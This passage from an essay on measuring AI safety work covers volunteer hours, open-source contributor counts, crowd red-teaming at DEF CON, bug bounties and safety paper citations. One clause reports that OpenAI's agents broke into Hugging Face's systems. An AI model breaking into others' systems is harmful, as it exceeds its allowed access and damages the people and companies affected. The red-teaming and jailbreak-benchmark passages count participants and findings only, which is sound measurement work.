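Participants spent some of this time learning how to do research. In Mexico the weekend began with talks and a three-hour practice hackathon, where the organizers found that many participants expected to build a product, and mentors had to explain what a research question was. If five of the 20 hours go to this kind of learning, the 50 researcher-years become 37.5.

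Fellows are far fewer than hackathon participants, but each gives much more time. If the 105 fellows each worked ten hours a week for 20 weeks, they supplied 21,000 hours, or 10.5 researcher-years. That is a fifth of the hackathon total from a group about one fiftieth the size. Their hours are also easier to use, because someone who works for months can design a better experiment after the first one fails, while people with only a weekend will mostly make first attempts.

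### How official statistics count volunteers

Governments mostly measure volunteering by asking people directly rather than by using sign-up lists. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, recommends adding questions to the household surveys that countries already use to measure employment. The ILO's *Volunteer work measurement guide* (2021) defines volunteer work as "any unpaid, non-compulsory activity to produce goods or provide services for others". Interviewers ask people aged 15 and over what volunteer work they did in the past four weeks, for whom, and for how many hours. Anyone who did at least an hour counts as a volunteer. Interviewers should avoid asking one member of a household about another, since people often don't know what unpaid work their relatives do.

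The ILO's rules exclude from volunteers any research fellow whose stipend is at least a third of local market wages, any engineer who helps a charity during paid working hours, and any student whose degree requires the work. Hackathon participants are harder to classify because volunteer work has to be for others, and a beginner who spends a weekend learning how to test a chatbot may be the main person to benefit.

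A statistician can estimate a volunteer's annual hours by multiplying the hours reported for the past four weeks by 13. This works well for somebody who edits articles every Tuesday. But someone whose only volunteering is a 20-hour hackathon each summer would be recorded as giving 260 hours a year if interviewed just after it. The error disappears on average if the interviews take place throughout the year, because only one such person in 13 will have been to a hackathon in the previous four weeks. The ILO recommends spreading interviews out for this reason.

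National surveys are too small to count AI safety volunteers. The ILO's *Manual on the measurement of volunteer work* (2011) describes an American survey of about 60,000 households, roughly one in 2,200. If 5,000 Americans volunteered in AI safety, the survey would reach about two. Researchers could send the same questions to AI safety groups' mailing lists, but active volunteers would be more likely to reply than people who had stopped volunteering, so the average hours reported would be too high.

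The wording of survey questions also affects the count. The UN's volunteering program, UNV (2025), estimates that 34.5 percent of the world's working-age population, or 2.1 billion people, volunteer in a given month. Its previous report had put the rate at 14.9 percent. The increase came mainly from adding a new survey that was better at picking up help people give each other directly, without any organization, and UNV warns against reading it as a boom in volunteering. A survey of AI safety volunteers could find a similar increase if it asked whether people had answered a beginner's questions online or read a stranger's draft.

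### What an hour is worth

Hours can also be expressed in money. Some funders, including the EU's Erasmus+ program, let organizations count volunteer hours as part of their own contribution to a project, according to UNV. This gives organizations a reason to record hours carefully, but also to overcount them.

In its manual, the ILO describes two ways to price volunteers' time. Replacement cost is what an organization would have to pay someone to do the same work. Opportunity cost is what the volunteer could have earned in the same time. The ILO recommends replacement cost because it comes closer to what the work is worth to the people who receive it.

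Suppose a machine-learning engineer spends 100 hours writing introductory articles for an AI safety website. The manual lists average American wages from 2008, which are out of date but adequate for an example. People in media and arts jobs at advocacy organizations earned $26.19 an hour, so the replacement cost is $2,619. People in computing and mathematical jobs earned $35.82, so the opportunity cost is $3,582. Some analysts would put the opportunity cost at zero if the engineer would otherwise have watched television.

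An engineer who earns $150 an hour today would have an opportunity cost of $15,000 for the same articles. Opportunity cost is therefore a poor measure of what the website gained. It can help the engineer decide whether to write or to work overtime and donate the pay. At the 2008 wages, and ignoring tax, the pay from 100 hours of computing work would fund about 137 hours of a writer's work. But many engineers have a fixed salary and wouldn't be paid for overtime.

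Replacement cost also has problems. The engineer may write half as fast as a professional, and some researchers would then halve the value to about $1,310. The engineer may also catch technical mistakes that a professional writer would miss. The method assumes the website would otherwise have hired someone. If it couldn't afford to, there would have been no articles without the volunteer, and the value of the volunteer's work depends on whether anyone needed the articles. Both methods give the same figure for an article with 50,000 readers as for one with none.

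### Work that goes uncounted

Paid safety researchers also do unpaid work, such as reviewing papers for conferences, commenting on drafts and mentoring beginners. Under the ILO's rules, a review is volunteer work only if the researcher writes it outside paid hours. A review written during paid hours is already part of the researcher's FTE, so adding it to a volunteer total would count it twice. Reviews written in free time usually aren't counted anywhere. If 500 researchers each reviewed four papers a year in their free time, at five hours a paper, that would be 10,000 hours, or five researcher-years.

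Moderation, translation and upkeep are easy to miss because they leave little to point to. Someone who spends ten minutes a day removing spam from a forum gives about 60 hours a year, but nobody notices the work when it is done well. AISafety.com, a website that lists courses, jobs and events in the field, also keeps a list of *Volunteer projects*. In March 2026 it had 34 entries, including translations of key documents and a dataset of alignment research. Of these, 17 were active, 14 needed someone to run them and three were on hold. Active projects could also be short of people. The dataset, for example, needed a maintainer. One of the ideas without an owner was a "Lifetime Contribution" score, the number of hours a person has put into reducing catastrophic risks. The proposal treats hours as a rough guide to a person's foresight, agency and altruism, but they reflect the person's free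 time at least as well.

According to its page *About us*, AISafety.com has one full-time and one part-time employee (1.25 FTEs), more than 30 volunteers, and a budget of about $100,000 a year. Volunteers are over 90 percent of the team by headcount, but their share of the hours depends on how much each one does. The paid staff work about 2,500 hours a year. To match that, 30 volunteers would each have to give 83 hours a year, or about an hour and 40 minutes a week. Many probably give less, since they tend to come for one project and then leave. The project lead also runs a reading group that has met more than 300 times. If eight people came for an hour and a half each time, they spent more than 3,600 hours there in total, though most of that would be learning rather than work for others.

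Volunteers for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, lobby politicians, give talks and organize protests. PauseAI says that volunteers also run most of its national groups. This work isn't research, so it can be counted in FTEs but not in researcher-years. PauseAI US asks leaders of local groups for five to ten hours a week, and the job listing *Local Group Leader* says the organization is active in 20 cities. With one leader in each city, that would be 2.5 to 5 FTEs, not counting anyone the leaders recruit.

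PauseAI's sign-ups are a poor measure of its volunteers' hours. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100 in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week when a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI would gain 34 full-time equivalents if all 681 gave two hours a week, but only 1.7 if one in 20 did.

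Whether protesters count as volunteers also depends on the definition. The ILO's rules count organizing a march as volunteer work, but not walking in it, because marching produces no goods or services. The broader UN definition of volunteering that UNV uses elsewhere in its report does include protesting. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a march past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak. One of the organizing groups put attendance over the whole day at 500, which can also be right because people come and go.

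For a protest, headcount is a better measure than hours, because organizers want to show politicians how many people care. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests had doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 at the February march to about 600 by September. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds" at a later London march, which is too vague to confirm or refute the trend.

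### What volunteers cost

Volunteers need people to recruit, train and supervise them. Apart says that $12,500 pays for a hackathon for 300 people, or about $42 each. If each person works 20 hours, that is roughly $2 an hour. A fellow costs Apart about $5,000, or $25 an hour if the fellow works 200 hours. Apart's partners donate computing power on top of this.

Local organizers often work unpaid, so their time doesn't appear in the budget. The Mexican hubs cost only about $35 per attendee, but six organizers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, six mentors and six helpers supported the 65 attendees. At least one person filled two of these 42 roles. If each role took ten hours over the weekend, and each organizer also worked five hours a week for the 12 weeks of preparation, there would be 780 hours of support for 1,300 hours of participants' work.

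A volunteer supervised by a paid specialist can take up more of the supervisor's time than they save. PauseAI says that a paid employee is responsible for each volunteer team at its international organization. For example, an employee might spend four hours training a new volunteer and then half an hour a week checking their work, while the volunteer works two hours a week and takes twice as long over each task as the employee would.

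| Volunteer stays for | Employee hours saved | Employee hours spent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 10 weeks | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 weeks | 50 | 29 | 21 |

In this example, ten volunteers who each leave after a month lose the organization a total of 20 hours of staff time, while one who stays for a year saves it 21. Counting sign-ups would make the ten look more valuable. The calculation leaves out what volunteers learn, which may be the main benefit for Apart, since it runs hackathons partly to find future researchers.

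The Bogotá organizer concluded that the hub had enough talent and money, at $104 per participant, but not enough organizer time. After the hackathon, participants wanted to keep working, and one part-time volunteer couldn't keep up with them.

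## Counting code and test findings from open communities

People who write code for open projects leave a public record, which makes them easier to count than people who help at a hackathon. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can copy a program, change it and send the change back. Programmers call a saved set of changes a commit and a proposed one a pull request. The maintainers, who run the project, review each pull request and either merge it into the program or reject it. GitHub records the author and date of each step, and the service Ecosyste.ms totals these records.

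### Three tools for safety research

EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness runs the same tests on many AI models. Ecosyste.ms' *lm-eval* lists 292 people who had made commits to it by May 2025. By September, 484 people had opened pull requests, and 795 had opened issues, which are usually bug reports or requests. EleutherAI could reasonably give any of these figures as its number of contributors. The maintainers had merged 1,171 of the 1,864 pull requests, so some of the 484 people probably have no code in the program.

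Five people made about 66 percent of the 2,953 commits, and more than half of the committers made only one. The count of 292 committers is slightly too high because some people appear under more than one email address. Two of the top five do, and treating each address as a separate person would put the top five's share at 63 percent.

Commit totals also depend on how people record their work. One programmer may make ten small commits where another makes one large one, and maintainers can combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it. The harness has had about 2.5 commits for each merged pull request over its whole life, but only about one more recently (390 commits in the year to May 2025 and 418 merged pull requests in the year to September). Someone who contributed early may have more commits than someone who did the same amount of work later. The top five contributors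 made only 40 percent of the commits in the year to May, but this may be because the work is spreading out or just because the maintainers are recording it differently.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of AI models. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* lists 1,613 pull requests from 155 authors by about September 2025. Three accounts opened exactly 1,000 of them, and two of those accounts seem to belong to the same person. Another 33 came from a bot that updates the outside software Inspect depends on.

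TransformerLens helps researchers study what happens inside a model. An early, undated snapshot, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats*, shows 102 pull requests from 36 authors, and one maintainer had opened 43 of the requests. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bryce13950 issue stats* shows that by November 2025 the same maintainer had opened 270, plus 19 at an older GitHub address. Counting only the current address leaves out those 19 and everyone else's early work.

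### What each count rewards

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones, has far more contributors than any of these tools. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changesets (roughly, commits) from 2,141 developers in a single release. Each way of ranking the developers puts a different person first.

| Measure | First place in Linux 6.19 | What that person did |
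|---|---|---|
| Changesets | Kuninori Morimoto, 459 | Reorganized the code for sound |
| Lines changed | Miguel Ojeda, 58,000 | Added a modified copy of an existing library |
| Reviews | Charles Keepax, 310 | Checked other people's changes, mostly to the code for sound |
| Tests | Dan Wheeler, 89 | Tried out other people's changes |
| Sign-offs on others' changes | Jakub Kicinski, 991 | Accepted changes as a maintainer |

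Counting changesets rewards people who split their work into small pieces. Counting lines rewards people who submit a lot of code, even if somebody else wrote it. A maintainer has at least accepted each merged change, but counting merged changes gives a spelling correction as much credit as a new test. Counting reviews gives credit for work that the other measures miss. Keepax, for example, averaged more than four reviews a day over the 70-day cycle. But a review can take a minute or an afternoon, and the count treats both the same.

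The ranking of companies also depends on what is counted. Intel leads by changesets, Google by lines, and Meta by sign-offs. Meta has 11.8 percent of the sign-offs but only 2.6 percent of the changesets because, as Corbet explains, it employs maintainers who handle many patches by other people.

None of these figures measures whether anyone uses the code. Inspect had 1.9 million downloads in one month, compared with about 720,000 for the harness, but downloads are an unreliable measure of use. Automated systems often reinstall a program each time they run, so one team can account for thousands of downloads.

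Named users are better evidence. UK AISI reports that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo said Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", a rough guide to the staff time it saved. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval*, the harness is used in hundreds of papers and by dozens of organizations, including Nvidia and Cohere. Not all of this is safety work, since companies also use such tests to make their models more capable. EleutherAI says the new tests in one 2025 release covered knowledge in Arabic as well as moral reasoning.

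### Edits and surviving text on Wikipedia

In 2006 the programmer Aaron Swartz questioned a claim by Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, that a core group of about 500 people wrote most of the encyclopedia. Wales had counted edits and found that the most active 2 percent of users, about 1,400 people, had made 73.4 percent of them. *A new look at who writes Wikipedia* (2006) describes a program Swartz wrote to measure how much of each edit remained in the latest version of some randomly chosen articles.

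Swartz reached the opposite conclusion. An outsider typically added a block of information in one edit, and insiders then made several edits to tidy it up. *Who Writes Wikipedia* (2006) reprints his finding that insiders made most of the edits but outsiders provided "nearly all of the content". Slashdot's *Who (Really) Writes Wikipedia* quotes his example of the article on anacondas. The user who wrote the largest part of it had edited it only twice, while the user with the most edits seemed to have no text in the final version.

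Counting surviving text gives far too much credit to people who restore a page after a vandal has blanked it, as the blog post *Aaron Swartz* (2006) pointed out. If a vandal deletes a 5,000-word article and another user puts it back, a simple program credits that user with 5,000 words.

Other researchers later also took readers into account. Wikipedia (2007) describes their measure, the persistent word view, which credits an editor whenever someone views a version of a page that contains the editor's words. The top 10 percent of editors by number of edits received 86 percent of these views. That supports Wales, although Swartz could still be right that unregistered users often write the bulk of an article. Weighting by views also gives more credit for work on popular articles, so someone who wrote the only good account of an obscure disease would get very little.

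A similar measure for safety tools would credit people for code that is still in the program, weighted by how often others run it. Someone who wrote one test that a government institute runs on every new model would rank above someone who wrote ten tests that nobody uses. But companies rarely publish how often they run a test, and a rarely used test for an ability that could cause a catastrophe may matter more than a popular test of arithmetic.

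### Paid and unpaid programmers

GitHub's records don't show who was paid. For Linux, Corbet finds this out by matching developers to their employers. A developer commenting on the 2026 statistics told a newcomer to expect an email asking whether to count them under a company or as an individual.

For version 6.19, Corbet identified 227 employers. People with no employer behind their work made 3.9 percent of the changesets, and people whose employer he didn't know made another 9.8 percent. If the other labels are right, the unpaid share was between 3.9 and 13.7 percent. For version 6.16, in 2025, LWN, the news site that publishes the statistics, listed 6.5 percent with no employer and 8.8 percent unknown, a range of 6.5 to 15.3 percent. The ranges overlap, so it's unclear whether the unpaid share declined. Developers with no employer behind them gave only 1.6 percent of the sign-offs in 6.19,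 so they had a smaller role in approving changes than in writing them.

The same method gives a rough answer for Inspect. Seven of its 15 busiest accounts have names that suggest a link to the British government, and the owner of one of these seven also owns the busiest account. Together these eight accounts opened 792 of the 1,613 pull requests, or 49 percent, so people paid by the government probably did about half the work or more.

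The evidence is thinner for the EleutherAI harness. At least four committers used Intel email addresses, but many used personal ones. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists affiliations for some authors, including Carnegie Mellon, MIT, the AI company Mistral and a securities firm. An affiliation doesn't establish whether someone contributed as a volunteer, since a person at a securities firm may well have written the code in their own time.

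Volunteer code can require a lot of paid work, as it did for Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes groups of five to ten volunteer engineers who worked for five weeks under one manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed before any coding began. Volunteers then checked each other's code in pairs and ran a model on part of the test to see whether its score came within 5 percent of the published one. UK AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for coordinating the volunteers.

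Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that ran *Inspect Evals*, had asked UK AISI to fund 3.0 full-time-equivalent staff and received money for 1.2, according to its 2025 appeal for donations. It needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to answer most pull requests and bug reports promptly, and expected to have fewer than 45. Volunteers could have doubled their output without adding much to *Inspect Evals*, because nobody would have had time to review the extra work. The main senior engineer joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and became a paid contractor in January 2025, a change that a count of his pull requests would not show.

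The project later became less open to new contributors. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* says the project no longer accepts code for new tests, and asks people to keep it elsewhere and add a listing to a register. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), by November 2026 the maintainers took pull requests only from people they had already approved. Everyone else could report a problem and upload the records of a test run. Pull requests from newcomers will presumably fall, even if just as many people find errors. AI coding tools, on the other hand, raise activity counts by making pull requests easier to produce.

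### Crowds that test AI models

People can also contribute by finding flaws in a model. At the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that participants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, seven judges scored their submissions, and winners got a graphics card.

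If each person took part in one full session, the crowd supplied

2,244 people × 50 minutes = 1,870 hours,

or a little under one researcher-year. It may have been more. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, give an average of 3.82 conversations per user, but 17,469 conversations divided by 2,244 users is 7.8. If the organizers had divided by sessions instead, there would have been about 4,570 sessions and 3,800 hours.

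Participants made 6,384 submissions, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42 percent. The slides give 45.39 percent, perhaps because the organizers left out about 430 submissions that nobody had judged. Each judge had an average of 912 submissions to score. At three minutes per submission, the judging would have taken about 320 hours in total, or one hour of judging for every six hours of testing.

The 2,702 accepted submissions revealed fewer than 2,702 different flaws. If each of the eight developers supplied one model, the 21 tasks made 168 combinations of task and model, with an average of about 16 accepted submissions each. Some submissions for the same combination would have revealed different weaknesses, but many probably repeated each other.

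The organizers of the 2024 event asked for more evidence. According to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, participants used Inspect to examine a single model and report its flaws. The winner of the prize for best single submission explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* that a flaw counted only if the model card, which describes what the model should do, didn't already cover it. One participant, Farley, writes in *GRT2 Review* that he learned a report needed several examples and an argument against the statistics in the model card. He resubmitted one with nine more examples and the percentage of wrong answers. Such a report takes much longer to produce than a 2023 submission and gives a developer more information, so a fall in the number of findings from one year to the next wouldn't mean the crowd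 had achieved less.

Bug bounties avoid some of the double counting, because companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. In a hypothetical bounty, 200 people spend 15 hours each and submit 400 reports in total. The company finds 100 reports valid, but 60 of those repeat earlier ones, leaving 40 distinct flaws. At $2,000 per flaw, it pays $80,000 for 3,000 hours of work, or about $27 an hour, and at least 160 of the 200 people get nothing. The payout is therefore a poor measure of effort, and a low number of flaws could mean either that the model is safe or that the participants were unskilled.

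Duplicates do have a use, because they help to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and a second team, working separately, finds 20, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The estimated total is

30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50 flaws.

The teams have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

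### Do open weights bring in more safety workers?

Supporters of releasing model weights often compare AI with open-source software such as Linux, where strangers can find and fix bugs because they can read the code. If the same holds for AI, releasing weights could bring in far more people to find and fix flaws than any company employs.

Counting people favors outsiders more than counting hours does. EleutherAI's harness has received pull requests from 484 people, more than twice the roughly 200 who work on safety at OpenAI. If each contributor gave 20 hours, they supplied 9,680 hours, or 4.8 researcher-years, over five years. Five maintainers working full time throughout would add 25 researcher-years. OpenAI's 200 people could supply more than the combined total in a few months if they spent all their time on research. Outsiders' total across all projects is larger, though, because the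 harness is only one of them.

Potential contributors also far outnumber actual ones, and many who do contribute soon leave. Corbet found that 36 percent of 5,424 people who first contributed to Linux between 2019 and mid-2022 never contributed to another release, and just under 20 percent were still contributing in 2025.

Much outside work doesn't need open weights. The harness and Inspect can test closed models over the internet, and DEF CON participants tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic without having the weights. But outsiders who find a flaw in a closed model have to rely on the company to fix it.

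TransformerLens is a stronger case for release. *Transformer Lens* explains that the library loads an open model and lets users see and change its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model unless the company gives them special access. Counting the library's programmers also misses most of its benefit, which comes from the researchers who use it.

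Counting safety papers that use open-weight models would capture more of that benefit, but it would still overstate what release adds. Some researchers choose an open model only because it is free and could have done the same study on a closed one. The library's description also refers to models in the style of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. If researchers can learn what they need from old, weak models, their work is no reason to release the most powerful ones. The case for release is stronger if findings from weak models don't carry over to more powerful ones.

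None of these counts includes people who use open models to do harm. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that even tests like theirs could help someone make a model better at harmful tasks. Fixes also work differently for model weights than for Linux. Linux users want the repaired version because the bug threatens them, but someone who wants a model to help with a crime has no reason to install a safer version, and the developer can't take back the old one.

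## Counting papers and citations

A research paper usually lists its authors' employers, so it is easier to credit to an institution than code is. Databases such as OpenAlex record these employers and each paper's citation count, which lets a small team count thousands of papers. The result still depends on which papers the team treats as safety research and how it splits credit for a paper among several institutions.

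### Which papers are about safety

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included only technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They searched the websites by hand and used a program to find titles with certain safety terms on arXiv, where machine learning researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication.

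Of the 80 papers, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. None were about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

Delaney and colleagues issued a correction in September 2024 because a coding error had left some papers out of the first version of their study. Seven of their eleven topics have three papers or fewer, so a bug that drops two papers could make it look as if the companies had abandoned a topic. Under the study's first-author rule, a company gets full credit for a paper that one employee led with nine professors, but no credit for a paper that a professor led with nine employees unless it is on the company's website.

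Conference papers give a larger sample. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all papers. The number of papers roughly doubled every year, while McAleese estimated that technical safety staff grew by about 21 percent a year. Both figures could be right, because a machine learning professor who takes up a safety topic, or starts describing the same work as safety, adds to the paper count without joining any organization on McAleese's list.

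In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found 2,874 papers purely about safety at twelve conferences, compared with 2,182 in Silva and Oduro's count. The totals are similar, but the two teams mostly counted different papers. When Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research, their own model classified only 27 percent as safety and most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller count work on making any kind of model more robust, whereas Silva and Oduro limit safety to highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

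Language models also make mistakes when they sort papers. Silva and Oduro had a second model re-sort some of the papers, and one of them checked 131 labels on which the models disagreed. The check supported the original label in 96 cases, or 73 percent. It can't reveal papers to which both models gave the same wrong label.

Using a looser definition, *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models within two years of ChatGPT's launch. The companies' 80 papers were counted under a much stricter definition, so dividing 80 by that total would greatly understate the companies' share of safety research.

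### Splitting a paper among institutions

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They kept those with words such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract, then used a language model to select the ones about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. The scope is broad and includes privacy, bias and the effects of AI products on users.

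Many of these papers have authors at several institutions. The simplest method, whole counting, gives each institution one paper for any paper with at least one of its authors. A paper by people at four institutions then counts four times. Fractional counting splits the paper, and its citations, in proportion to each institution's share of the authors:

institution's share = its authors on the paper ÷ all authors on the paper.

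In an example from Strauss and colleagues, a paper has four authors, two of them at OpenAI. OpenAI's share is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so it gets credit for half a paper. If the paper has 200 citations, OpenAI gets credit for 100 of them. An institution's total is the sum of its shares over all its papers.

The formula gives all authors equal credit. On a paper with four authors, someone who ran experiments for a year gets the same quarter as someone who only suggested an idea. The formula also requires a rule for authors with two employers. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to a single institution, choosing one of the eleven in their study where possible. A researcher who divides the week between Google DeepMind and a university outside the study therefore counts entirely for Google DeepMind.

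Their results look quite different depending on the measure:

| What Strauss and colleagues counted | Six universities | Five companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers, whole | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety and reliability papers, fractional | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| All generative AI papers, fractional | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Citations of all generative AI papers, fractional | 78,858 | 119,845 | 60% |

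For safety papers, fractional counting raises the companies' share a little because university papers lose more credit to coauthors elsewhere, but the universities still lead by a wide margin. The last two rows cover all generative AI research, most of which is unrelated to safety. In those rows, the universities have more than twice as many papers, but the companies have about 50% more citations, with an average of 78 per paper compared with 22 for the universities.

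The companies lead in citations only because of Google DeepMind, which has 69,453. The other four companies together have 50,392, fewer than the universities. Strauss and colleagues combined DeepMind with the rest of Google, so some of the 69,453 citations belong to teams that were never in DeepMind.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reportedly have far more safety citations than any of the six universities, although the source doesn't give totals. So universities publish more safety papers, but the most cited papers come disproportionately from these three companies.

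### One missing paper

OpenAI has 17,709 citations in the table's general data. That figure leaves out its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Strauss and colleagues explain in a footnote that their data seem to contain just an earlier version, with no citation count. Adding the 13,000 gives

17,709 + 13,000 = 30,709,

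an increase of 73 percent. The average for OpenAI's 64 papers would go from 278 citations to about 480.

Correcting this omission would extend companies' lead on citations. The omission matters much more for comparisons between companies, because a single paper can have more citations than all of one company's papers combined. Anthropic's papers in the data, for example, have 8,127 citations in total.

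Paper counts are less sensitive to a single omission, but they also have gaps. OpenAlex had no papers by Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues took them from the company's website. They did the same for OpenAI but not for Meta, whose output they probably undercounted. They also counted research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's blogs, but would not have counted a professor's blog post.

Repeating their study today could give different results even if nobody's output had changed. SUB Göttingen's *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* describes records that list authors but not where they work. According to Jahn, users noticed a drop in affiliation data after OpenAlex released a new version in November 2025. Papers without this data don't count toward any institution's total.

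### What citations reward

Citations are better evidence of a paper's usefulness than publication alone, because a citation shows that somebody at least knew of the paper. But it is hard to tell what a cited paper was used for. The missing OpenAI paper, for example, describes a way of training models with human feedback. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed that approach for safety, and that it also makes models more helpful to users. Many of the paper's 13,000 citations may therefore come from people who wanted a better chatbot. A technique that only made models safer would have fewer potential users, and presumably fewer citations.

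Citations also take time to accumulate. A paper from 2020 had five years to collect them before Strauss and colleagues finished gathering data, while one from March 2025 had almost none. Chu and colleagues therefore divide citations by the number of days since release. A paper with 400 citations after 1,000 days scores 0.4 a day, less than the 0.9 for a paper with 90 citations after 100 days. They also exclude self-citations.

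One study examined 31 benchmarks, sets of tests for comparing models, that cover three safety problems: getting around a model's rules, hiding instructions in its input, and false statements by the model. Two of the researchers tried to run the code for each benchmark, and 39 percent of the benchmarks worked without changes. Benchmarks with code that ran had more citations per day than those with no available code, but well-written code made no detectable difference.

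The authors' prominence mattered more. Chu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between a benchmark's citations per day and the highest h-index among its authors, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. A person's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. The study can't rule out that prominent researchers have better ideas, but their code was no better by the standard measures, so some of the citations probably come from reputation. If so, a volunteer with no earlier papers would get fewer citations for an equally good benchmark.

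Databases can add another bias. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026) reports that OpenAlex more often lacks the reference lists of papers from less prestigious institutions. When a reference list is missing, every paper on it loses a citation. Strauss and colleagues avoided most of this problem by taking citation counts from Google Scholar.

Even a widely cited result may be wrong, and neither paper counts nor citation counts show whether anybody has repeated the experiments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study of ten safety papers, none of which had any independent verification. One person assessed all ten papers, and the sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the field. Even if it were random, the true share of papers with independent verification could be above a quarter.

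### Safety as a share of what companies publish

Comparing a company's safety papers with its other papers seems like a good way to judge its priorities, because it accounts for the company's size. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, made this comparison using 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, about making AI more capable, or about something else. Finke counted a title as safety if its probability of being about safety rounded up to one, and fitted a curve to show how each company's share of safety titles changed over time.

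Anthropic's share fell, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023. He suggested that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

When Finke shared the analysis on a forum, a reader pointed out that it had missed the many safety posts Anthropic publishes only on a separate website for its alignment research. Finke replied that a new version would have to include that site. If half of the 86 Anthropic posts in the data were about safety and 40 safety posts were missing, including them would raise the safety share from 50 to 66 percent. If most of the missing posts were recent, they could also explain much of the decline.

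The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, about six a year, so one extra post on safety can noticeably change that year's share. Finke acknowledged that the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. He also thought it a serious flaw to weight every post equally, since a post on a company's front page and a paper in an index can represent very different amounts of work.

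Comparing the share of each AI lab's papers that are about safety can mislead, even with more data, because labs don't publish all their research. They publish little of their work on making language models more capable, because competitors could use it. Google DeepMind does publish its work on scientific problems, so its share of safety papers looks low next to that of a lab without a science program.

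In a hypothetical company, 100 research projects are about safety and 400 are about making models more capable. It publishes 60 of the safety projects and 40 of the others. Safety is 20 percent of its research but

60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60 percent

of its publications. The next year it does the same research, but publishes 80 of the capability projects to impress customers. The safety share of its publications drops to 60 ÷ 140, or 43 percent, although nothing has changed in its laboratories. Finke allowed that something like this might have happened at Anthropic, where the people working on products such as its coding tool had become more vocal.

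The share of a company's published research that is about safety is weak evidence of how the company divides its effort. To work out the true share, an outsider would need to know what fraction of each kind of work the company publishes, and nobody outside can check this without access to company data. Still, a company that publishes no safety research gives outsiders nothing to use.

### Work that never becomes a paper

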